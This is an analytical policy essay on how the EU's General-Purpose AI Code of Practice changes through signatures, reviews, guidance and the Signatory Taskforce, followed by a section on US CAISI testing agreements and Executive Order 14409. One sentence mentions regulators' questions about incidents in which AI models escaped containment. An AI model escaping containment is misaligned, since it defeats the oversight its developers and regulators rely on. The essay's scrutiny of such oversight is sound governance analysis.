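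Developers could then rely on the Code by signing it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission supervises a developer. The European Commission (2025) promises in its questions and answers on signing to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and to trust them more. A developer that has not signed must report what it does instead and explain why this satisfies the Act, for example by comparing its measures with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. These differences have mattered more since enforcement began in August 2026, although models already on the market when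 the duties began have a further year to comply.

### One signature at a time

Article 56 contains only the outline of an amendment rule. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge. The Article sets no interval for reviews and no voting rule. The Commission supplied the rest in its questions and answers:

- The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.
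- It may facilitate formal updates in response to new technology, changes in risk or experience with the rules, and may propose a streamlined process for them.
- It will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it.
- A signatory may withdraw at any time.

The preamble of the March 2025 draft allowed the AI Office to facilitate updates "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign such updates". The recitals of the final Safety and Security chapter contain no such sentence, so the clearest statement that signatories must consent to updates is now on a web page that the Commission can edit. The form that developers complete provides a firmer basis for this requirement, because it commits them to the Code as published on 10 July 2025 and not to later versions.

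The Commission could lengthen the two-year interval between reviews without breaking the Act or the Code, and it has promised only to review the text, not to update it. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The chairs took nine months to write the original, although they think later rounds could be less thorough. If a review began in July 2027 and also took nine months, the new text would arrive in April 2028, 33 months after the first. Anthropic went through nine versions of its own policy in about that time.

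Each signatory decides for itself whether to accept an update. There is no vote, so a developer cannot veto the new text for others or be bound to it by a majority. Suppose an update adds a risk to the list that every signatory must assess. Company A signs the new text, company B leaves its old signature in place, and company C withdraws. Article 55 still requires all three to assess systemic risks.

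The AI Office would check A against the new text. C would have to demonstrate compliance in another way. If it used the comparison that the Commission suggests, it would have to explain how its own measures compare with the text it had rejected. An update can therefore influence developers that refuse it, though it does not bind them.

B's position is unclear, because the Commission has not explained what effect a signature on the old text has once a newer text exists. If the old text still counts as adequate, B can refuse the update without losing anything. If the Commission decides that only the new text is adequate, B's signature loses most of its value, and B is in much the same position as C.

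This makes the adequacy assessment the Commission's main way to pressure reluctant signatories. In July 2026, the amending law that postponed the high-risk rules also changed who makes the assessment. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the new wording of Article 56. The AI Office and the Board used to make the assessment together. Now the Commission makes it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states can still advise against downgrading the old text, but they no longer share the decision.

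Withdrawing the finding that the code is adequate would be drastic, because more than twenty companies follow it. Some will have built testing and reporting systems around it, which exposes them to hold-up, where regulators can demand more from them once they have invested. A transition period would reduce the harm. The Commission was similarly lenient in 2025, when it promised that signatories that could not implement everything at once would not necessarily count as breaking their commitments.

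Because xAI could sign just one chapter, developers can probably also accept or refuse updates chapter by chapter. That would make safety updates easier, since disputes over copyright would not have to delay them. It would also make refusal easier, because a developer could leave the Safety and Security chapter when it became too demanding and keep the benefits of the other two. How far the AI Office can tighten the text still depends on how much a signature matters to the developers that value it least.

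### Changes that need no signature

Besides persuading developers, the Commission has several routes to new rules, and most can bind a developer that objects.

| Route | Who decides | Who can stop it | Effect on a developer that objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated Code | Each signatory, for itself | Nobody, for the others | A standard of comparison only |
| Common rules | Commission | Member states, in a committee | Binding |
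| New compute threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council | Binding |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Commission, by not accepting it | Voluntary, but replaces the Code |
| Amended AI Act | Parliament and Council | Either of them | Binding |

Article 56 allows the Commission to write detailed common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It would do this through an implementing act, which puts a law into effect in the same way across the EU. The member states vote on such acts in a committee and can block them by a qualified majority. Common rules were the main threat while the experts were drafting the Code, because a developer that disliked the draft might otherwise face rules it had no part in writing.

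The Commission's threat to impose common rules is weaker now that the Code has met the August deadline. The Commission could impose them only after a finding that the Code is inadequate, and signatories would then lose their established way of showing compliance, perhaps before the new rules were ready. A developer might argue that the deadline also applied to that finding and that the power has lapsed, although the more natural reading is that it applied only to finishing the Code.

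Until July 2026, the Commission also had a milder option, which was to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not define this term, but on one reading non-signatories would also have had to measure their compliance against the code. The amending law removed this power. According to its recitals, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". A developer's consent now matters more, because the Commission can no longer extend an updated Code to companies that refuse to sign it.

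Delegated acts give the Commission more freedom, but only over certain subjects. One is the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which largely determines who needs the Safety and Security chapter. Suppose a signatory's largest model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act, and most of the chapter would probably no longer matter to that company, even though the Code's text had not changed. The chairs wanted the Commission to act on the threshold because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and thought the current figure might soon cover more than the most advanced models.

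The Commission can also amend the Act's lists of what developers must document for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. A signatory that kept filling in the Code's existing documentation form might then fall short of the law. So the Commission can change on its own who is covered and what they must document, but it needs signatures to change the Code's measures for testing models and reducing risks, which will probably go out of date fastest.

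A harmonised standard would end the Code's role. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, expects standards in August 2027 or later. If work on a standard began in early 2027 and took the usual three years, it would be finished in 2030, after two reviews of the Code. The drafters expected updates to the Code to ease the transition to a standard. However, a developer that dislikes an update could refuse it and seek better terms in the standard.

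### The proposal for emergency updates

In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. They wanted reviews on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "but only in very rare and exceptional cases".

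Two organisations had already commented on similar recommendations in the March draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft mostly consolidated what companies already did or had promised to do. It welcomed regular and emergency updates because they might strengthen the code over time. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from the model-sharing platform, called regular updating essential because it would let companies concentrate on immediate risks instead of having to predict the technology years ahead.

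Emergency updates could address new risks faster than ordinary reviews. Suppose that, shortly after a review ends, researchers discover a cheap way to remove the safeguards from most leading models. Under the ordinary schedule, the Code might not mention it for more than two years. An emergency update could require every signatory to test for the weakness within, say, 30 days.

But an update that takes effect immediately cannot wait for signatures, so signatories would have to agree in advance to rules they had not seen. That would give the Commission residual control rights over the Code. Some developers would probably refuse to sign on those terms. Others might sign because they could still withdraw, but then the emergency rule would bind them only until they left. Leaving during an emergency would attract attention, so the rule would still have some force. The Ada Lovelace Institute hopes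 for a stronger code, but that prospect might worry a developer, because signing a modest text could mean accepting a quick procedure for making it much stricter.

The Commission and developers already have other ways to respond in an emergency. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Code requires developers to reassess their frameworks after certain incidents. The main advantage of an emergency update is that it would give all signatories the same precise instruction at once, which neither of these measures does. A temporary update would keep most of that advantage. It could apply immediately to signatories that had agreed to the procedure, then lapse after about 90 days for any that did not sign the update. The Commission would gain time to make its case, and developers would know how long they had to follow a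 hastily written text.

The Commission adopted the two-year schedule but no emergency mechanism. The "streamlined process" it mentions could include one, though the Commission has not said so. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have proposed that process or announced a review of the Code. For now, the Commission can issue guidance on the existing text, and the AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce on applying the Code consistently.

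### What the Code requires when a framework changes

Company frameworks change much more often than the Code, and the Safety and Security chapter regulates how they change. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's framework must describe how the company will update it. As in California, the developer writes its own amendment rule, but the Code adds several requirements to that rule.

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to keep its framework up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". The company must assess the framework within 12 months of placing a model on the market and every 12 months after that. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has become or will become materially inadequate. The Code gives three examples:

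- The company will change how it develops models in a way that could make the risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, suggests that its risks are unacceptable.
- Risks have changed materially, for example because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

The second example means an accident at one company can trigger a review at its competitors. Under the third example, a method that removes safeguards, as in the earlier case, would oblige every affected signatory to reassess its framework without any change to the Code.

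In each assessment, the company considers whether its measures suit how it develops and uses its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It also lists any times it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans remedies if such failures could happen again. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 would have belonged on this list. The company does the assessment itself, and Measure 1.3 does not require an outsider to check it.

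Signatories must also update their frameworks as their models improve. For the risks the Code specifically names, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the signatory must add another. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning of the next change. These requirements are minimal, and Anthropic's decision to plan safeguards only one level ahead would probably have satisfied them. Replacing a numerical limit with general language would be harder to justify, although a tier can be measurable without being a number.

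For every update, the company must write a changelog that explains how and why it changed the framework, with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. California allows 30 days and covers only material modifications, but it requires the company to publish them, whereas Measure 1.4 gives access only to the AI Office. Officials who have both versions can compare them directly, which helps when changelogs are vague, as Zhu found. Researchers and journalists, who have caught many of the changes so far, cannot do this unless the company also publishes the text.

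A developer does not need the AI Office's consent to update its framework. Under the Code, a developer that wants to cut its outside testing from six weeks to two could confirm the new framework on a Monday, release its model on Tuesday and give the AI Office access to the framework the following Monday. Measure 1.1 requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, but does not make clear whether an update restarts that period.

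Unlike California's Attorney General, the Commission could object to the new rule itself. It could argue that two weeks of testing is no longer state of the art, or that the company has not reduced its risks enough to satisfy Article 55. A signatory can therefore amend its framework, but a weaker version may put it in breach. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the AI Office reads what it receives and how strictly it interprets "state-of-the-art".

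### The four questions for the EU Code

1. Who may propose a change? The AI Office organises reviews and formal updates of the Code, and developers and outside experts can press for them. Only the developer can propose a change to its own framework.
2. Who can block it? Each signatory can refuse an update for itself but cannot stop others from accepting it. Nobody outside the company can block a change to a framework in advance, although the Commission can later challenge the result.
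3. How long does it take? The AI Office has promised a review at least every two years, with no deadline for finishing an update. The original text took its chairs nine months. A framework can change at once, and the AI Office must have access within five business days.
4. What applies if there is no agreement? The 2025 text continues to apply to those who signed it, unless they withdraw, and the AI Act applies to everyone. If the Commission found the old text inadequate, signatories would need another way to show compliance, and it could impose common rules.

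## How the meaning of the EU Code can change without new text

A new interpretation of the existing Code can apply to every signatory at once, whereas an updated Code applies only to the developers that sign it. Signatories have agreed in advance to much of this reinterpretation. In recital 9 of the Safety and Security chapter, published by the European Commission, they accept that every commitment must be interpreted in light of its objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The recital justifies this approach, called purposive interpretation, by the pace of AI development. Signatories also accept that the chapter must be interpreted "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act".

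EU courts routinely interpret laws by their purpose, so the first part would not have surprised a developer's lawyers. The part about guidance goes further, because a developer that signed in July 2025 also accepted guidance written after that date. The chapter's chairs wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as the technology changed, and the European Commission has confirmed that the Office may clarify concepts in the Code.

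Recital 9 therefore gives the AI Office some of the residual control rights that an emergency update procedure would have given it. Its rights are narrower than under such a procedure because guidance can explain a commitment but not add one. For example, the chapter treats 20 business days as enough to test for most risks. The AI Office could explain which risks need longer, but it could hardly interpret this passage as requiring its approval before each release. The AI Act's definitions also prevail over any competing interpretation of the Code.

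New guidance can relax the Code as well as tighten it. The chairs asked the Commission to state that the duties for the riskiest models cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Under that interpretation, a model that was among the most capable at release might need much less assessment once newer models overtook it. The Commission could make this change through its guidelines, without a new signature or a vote in Parliament.

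### Terms that change with the technology

The Code also has terms whose meaning changes even if the AI Office does nothing.

| Term | Meaning in the chapter | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that developers of the riskiest models accept as best at a given time | Developers' own practice |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | New research by anyone |
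| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk | New risks and new methods |
| Acceptable | No definition; each developer sets its own criteria and justifies them | New criteria, or a stricter view of the justification |

The definition of best practice gives developers a reason to delay adopting expensive tests. If one company adopts such a test and others follow, it becomes best practice, and all of them may then have to keep using it, which is a form of the ratchet effect. The chapter reduces this problem by requiring "at least" the state of the art for many tasks, because university researchers can advance the state of the art without any developer's agreement. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a developer cannot avoid that requirement by refusing to sign the Code.

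The word "acceptable" gives developers the most freedom. A signatory may release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria for acceptability itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions it has little power over. In one of her examples, when GPT-6 Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

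The way refusals are scored can decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20. Its score is 70 per cent if refusals count as successes and 50 per cent if they count as failures. If the developer's next risk tier starts at 60 per cent, only the higher score puts the model in that tier. The chapter tells developers to give their testers enough support to fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The AI Office could therefore reasonably insist on OpenAI's cautious approach, or on retesting with the refusals removed, without amending the Code.

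Martino Lena would instead have the AI Office publish a list of the points where such judgements arise. Developers would have to explain their choice at each point but would remain free to make it. She proposes this for the next revision of the Code. Some of it could probably come sooner through guidance, since signatories must already record their key decisions and justify their choice of methods to the AI Office on request.

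Even a requirement defined by fixed numbers can become stricter. Signatories must protect their models against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. As AI tools improve, the same team and budget can achieve more, so signatories need better defences to meet the same requirement.

### A test that stops being good enough

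Imagine that a company signed the Code in August 2025 and tests its models for help with biological weapons by asking each question once. Its current model scores 45 per cent, safely below a risk tier that starts at 60. At the time, this method is state of the art. In spring 2026 researchers show that models do far better when they can use software tools and make several attempts. With the new method, the company's model would score 70. The Code's text has not changed, but the company's duties have:

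1. For its next model, the company must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's full abilities. Asking each question once no longer qualifies.
2. The model already on the market is affected too. Before releasing it, the company gave the AI Office a Model Report justifying why its risks were acceptable. A material improvement in evaluation methods is one of the chapter's examples of grounds for updating that report, if it seriously undermines the justification.
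3. The update requires a full new risk assessment, which puts the model above the 60 per cent tier.
4. If the company's criteria then make the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It may also have to restrict the model or withdraw it.
5. The company must also bring its framework up to date and explain the change in a changelog.

The hardest question is when the old method stopped being good enough. The researchers might publish the new method in March, two rivals might adopt it in June, and the AI Office might first ask about it in October. The strictest answer is March, because the state of the art goes beyond what developers have accepted. But a single paper may turn out to be wrong, and a developer cannot rebuild its tests every time a new paper appears.

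The chapter gives developers a "reasonable amount of time" to update a Model Report and requires effort proportionate to the risk. A less advanced method is enough if it conclusively rules out the risk, as it might for a much weaker model. A developer may also do less testing on a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe. If the older model loses that status, the developer has a fixed six months to find another comparison or do the full work. A similar deadline for replacing outdated test methods would make disputes about dates less important, though six months is a long time to rely on a test that misses a dangerous ability.

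The AI Office is already helping to determine what counts as state of the art in another area, external evaluation. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The chapter already requires independent external evaluators for most models and gives them a right to "adequate" access, time and information. If the experts conclude that only embedded evaluators can assess some risks properly, the AI Office could begin to treat anything less as inadequate. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic's chief executive had committed the company to embedded evaluators a few months before the call. One developer's voluntary promise may therefore influence what all signatories have to do.

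### How the Commission fills in the detail

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a long example of interpretation. It concerns Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two principles of EU law, that burdens should be proportionate and that a rule should have practical effect. It then adds practices from other safety-critical industries and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist.

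These methods can lead to different answers. Under one provision, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. Suppose a company appoints an executive who is responsible for neither but earns a large bonus whenever a new model launches. The appointment is allowed on the ordinary meaning of the words, but doubtful on a purposive interpretation, because the separation is meant to protect the executive's judgement from commercial pressure.

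The wording of Commitment 8 has not changed, but a company that ignores the checklist now has more to explain. How much more is uncertain, because the Commission published the document as a report and not as formal guidelines. Officials can still base questions on it, so a cautious developer would probably follow it.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Developers can discuss such interpretations with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, founded on 30 January 2026. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories joined. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and convenes it at least once a year, or more often if members ask. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and may comment on draft guidance. The Taskforce is modelled on a similar body under the EU's code on disinformation.

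The Taskforce cannot amend the Code. The European Commission says the Taskforce's rules of procedure are in a document called the Vademecum. Members adopted the rules by consensus but disagreed about how many votes should be needed to invite an outside expert. The options were a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity, which in a hypothetical group of 18 would mean 10, 12 or 18 votes. Under unanimity, one company could block a critic whom the other 17 wanted to invite.

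The Taskforce's discussion of risk forecasts shows how an open provision can gain a more definite meaning, and how slowly. A signatory can estimate when its models will pass the next risk tier as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it "may" take into account forecasts made with other developers. The chapter does not explain how developers should make joint forecasts, who should organise them or what a company should do if it disagrees with the result.

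There is a good case for companies forecasting together. An early date is likely to attract the AI Office's attention, so each company has some reason to give a late one. In a joint forecast, if two companies expect to pass a tier in 2027 and a third expects to pass it in 2030, the third has to explain the difference. Forecasting together would help less if all three had biased their estimates in the same direction. Companies would also have to avoid revealing their product plans to competitors, because doing so could breach competition law.

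Forecasting was a key topic at the Taskforce's third meeting in March 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Members discussed joint forecasts, and the AI Office promised to present a concrete approach. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Joint forecasts remain optional, and each signatory can still choose its own method. If the AI Office does publish an approach, guidance alone could not make joint forecasts mandatory, because the text says "may". But a company that ignored a good joint forecast would find it harder to justify its own estimate, as the chapter requires.

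### What the AI Office told developers in July 2026

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, discussed a more contentious topic, the competitor (or "marginal-risk") clauses in frameworks such as OpenAI's. The Safety and Security chapter does not mention these clauses. The AI Office told members that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

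This is a substantial reinterpretation. Before the meeting, a developer could argue that a risk was "acceptable" because a competitor's model already posed it. That argument is now much weaker, although neither the Code nor any company's framework has changed. The reinterpretation also addresses the danger that developers will lower their safeguards in response to each other. But the AI Office's position does not define what is exceptional, and in a competitive market a developer may often be able to point to a careless rival.

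The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the conditions as stricter, with demanding requirements for evidence and procedure. It adds that a developer must document which rival model it is using for comparison. The other accounts do not mention this requirement, so it may be the magazine's own inference. The article also says the AI Office has not settled how to judge whether a rival's model is really less safe.

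The AI Office also explained how developers could analyse the use of a released model to assess its risks. The Code already required monitoring after release, so the meeting probably changed which methods the AI Office expects to see, although the German article describes a shift from one-off tests to continuous monitoring. On copyright, CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that signatories must publish information about the programs that collect their training data, and that rights holders should be able to receive automatic notice when this information changes. No report of a fifth meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

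### Who has the last word

Neither Taskforce discussions nor guidance are binding. In a dispute, the AI Office would normally act first. It can ask for documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission takes the formal decisions and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

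The courts would decide whether the developer broke the AI Act, not the Code. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out that following the Code alone does not guarantee compliance. A developer that rejects the AI Office's interpretation of the Code can still argue that it meets Article 55 in another way. The EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content works similarly. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects that code to be the main reference point for authorities, although they still decide whether a company complies with the law.

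Guidelines restrict the Commission more than developers. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without good reasons compatible with equal treatment. That gives developers some protection against a sudden reversal. But in the same judgment, the Court let the Commission apply new guidelines on fines to earlier conduct, because the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. An AI developer that has signed recital 9 would find it hard to claim that new guidance was unforeseeable.

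Developers also have little incentive to take a dispute to court. They generally cannot challenge guidance directly, because it is not binding, so they would have to wait for a formal decision and then litigate for years. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would have to spend €10 million to follow a disputed interpretation. The maximum fine is €600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. Even if the company sees only a 5 per cent chance of that fine, the expected cost of refusing is €30 million, three times the cost of complying. The AI Office's interpretation may therefore prevail in practice on many questions that the Office has no legal authority to settle.

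This influence depends on whether developers could realistically be fined, and it extends beyond the signatories. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods used by developers that have not signed. A company such as Meta can therefore face interpretations that its competitors discussed with the AI Office in a body it does not belong to.

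### Shared knowledge and industry influence

The best argument for the Taskforce is that developers can tell officials what they need to know, such as whether a test works on the newest models and how long it takes. Without a common forum, each developer might also interpret the Code differently and learn that it was wrong only when the Commission opened a case. Consistency also helps the AI Office. GovAI found that officials have trouble comparing developers' evaluations of biological risk because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

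The main objection is that the companies subject to a rule help determine what it means. Even if they ask for nothing improper, officials may believe that a safeguard is impractical when every developer in the room says so and nobody there has tried to build it. Large companies can also send specialists to every discussion. According to the German article, smaller developers will probably struggle with the combined work on monitoring and copyright.

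Several safeguards limit this influence. The AI Office chairs the meetings, publishes the list of members and issues summaries, and the Taskforce's comments do not replace public consultation on guidance. The Taskforce may also gather views from outsiders. July's outcome suggests the companies do not always get what they want, since the AI Office narrowed a clause that favoured them. However, the summaries are brief and omit commercially confidential matters, and July's appeared 17 days after the meeting. Outsiders can learn what the AI Office concluded, but usually not which companies argued for something else or what evidence they gave.

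Outsiders can also contribute through two other bodies. The Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts appointed in June 2026, has already influenced enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. The Advisory Forum has commercial and non-commercial members, and in November it elected a co-chair from each group. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records discussions of AI companions and AI agents, but not of how to interpret the Code.

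Neither body has to review an interpretation from the Taskforce. The AI Office could fix this with fairly little effort by publishing each important new interpretation with its reasons and a start date, and asking the Scientific Panel to comment first. Developers would know how long they had to adapt, and outsiders could object before the interpretation became routine. For urgent risks, the AI Office could ask for comments afterwards.

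### The four questions for reinterpreting the Code

1. Who may propose a change? The AI Office can issue guidance or raise a question in the Taskforce, and signatories can ask for a meeting. Researchers can raise the state of the art simply by publishing a better method.
2. Who can block it? No developer has a veto. A court can reject the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, but usually only after the Commission has taken a formal decision against someone.
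3. How long does it take? There is no minimum or maximum. The AI Office stated its position on marginal-risk clauses at a single meeting, while its approach to joint forecasts was still missing about nine months after the discussion in March.
4. What applies if there is no agreement? Each developer follows its own interpretation at its own risk, and the AI Office enforces the Act according to its own. Until a court rules, the AI Office's interpretation is likely to prevail wherever a developer fears a fine more than the cost of complying.

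## US federal testing agreements and their lack of a fixed procedure

In the United States, developers let federal officials test their most capable models under voluntary agreements and a voluntary framework. The government has published neither, whereas developers and outsiders can read the EU's Code when the AI Office reinterprets it. During 2026 the US government also changed its side of the arrangement several times, with little or no notice.

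### What is public about the agreements

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in 2026.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials may test models before and after release, sometimes in classified facilities and with experts from other agencies. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement.

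The announcement does not mention how long the agreements last, how a party can leave, or who must consent to a change. It says they were drafted with the "flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. It also says CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Officials did not disclose the changes, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably agreed to the new terms, but nothing public shows what would have happened if they had refused.

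CAISI is also a weak partner for a long-term agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that it has no permanent legal standing, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and the next one left within months. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer can't be sure that the people it negotiates with will still be in charge when a dispute arises.

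### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days for two tasks. One was to build a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

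1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers still can't tell from the 30-day period when they can release a model to the public, because the period ends when trusted partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may be the only ones with access.

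The order also provides that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under this part of the order. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Who can change the benchmarks

The Director of the NSA decides the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmarks as well as develop them, so they can presumably replace tests as models improve. The order does not require them to consult developers, announce a change or delay its effect. The Federation of American Scientists' October analysis, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes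 that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the benchmarks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is covered if it completes 60 per cent of a secret set of hacking tasks. A developer's spring model scores 55 per cent and is not covered. The NSA lowers the threshold to 50 per cent over the summer, so the developer's autumn model is covered with the same score. If the developer learns only the outcome, it cannot tell whether its model has become more dangerous or the standard has become stricter. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer might find out why, but it has no right to be told.

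A developer also has little chance of contesting the change. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Other laws might still provide grounds for a lawsuit, but the developer would struggle to prove that officials had misapplied a threshold it had never seen. Its main protection is that it can decline to take part.

Developers had more influence over the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials finished the text by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House then presented it to companies at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it. The companies have since had to work largely from memory, so they could not compare the versions line by line if officials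 later changed the wording.

The framework's leaked wording leaves a lot to interpretation. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. One person described the definition to Axios as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Officials can therefore extend or narrow the framework's coverage without amending it, and without anyone else knowing for certain that they have done so.

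### Four decisions in May and June 2026

The first change was to the public information about the agreements. On 11 May, six days after CAISI's announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department had taken the announcement down. The link later led to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, and no known rule required the department to keep the page or remove it. Copies survive elsewhere and testing continued, so the deletion seems not to have changed the agreements.

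In June the government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, as Hsiao (2026) described on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI had released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May. Publication had been CAISI's practice, but apparently no rule guaranteed it. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume, arguing that open findings help researchers and let companies avoid insecure Chinese systems (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

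It is unclear whether or how the halt ended. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so CAISI must have published it after the reported directive. Yet AP still described publication as stopped in November. The directive may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception, but outsiders can't tell which without a public text.

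The most drastic decision came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a single company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over federal secrecy, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

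The department already had the legal powers behind the letter but had never used them in this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it involved no transfer of the technology or its source code.

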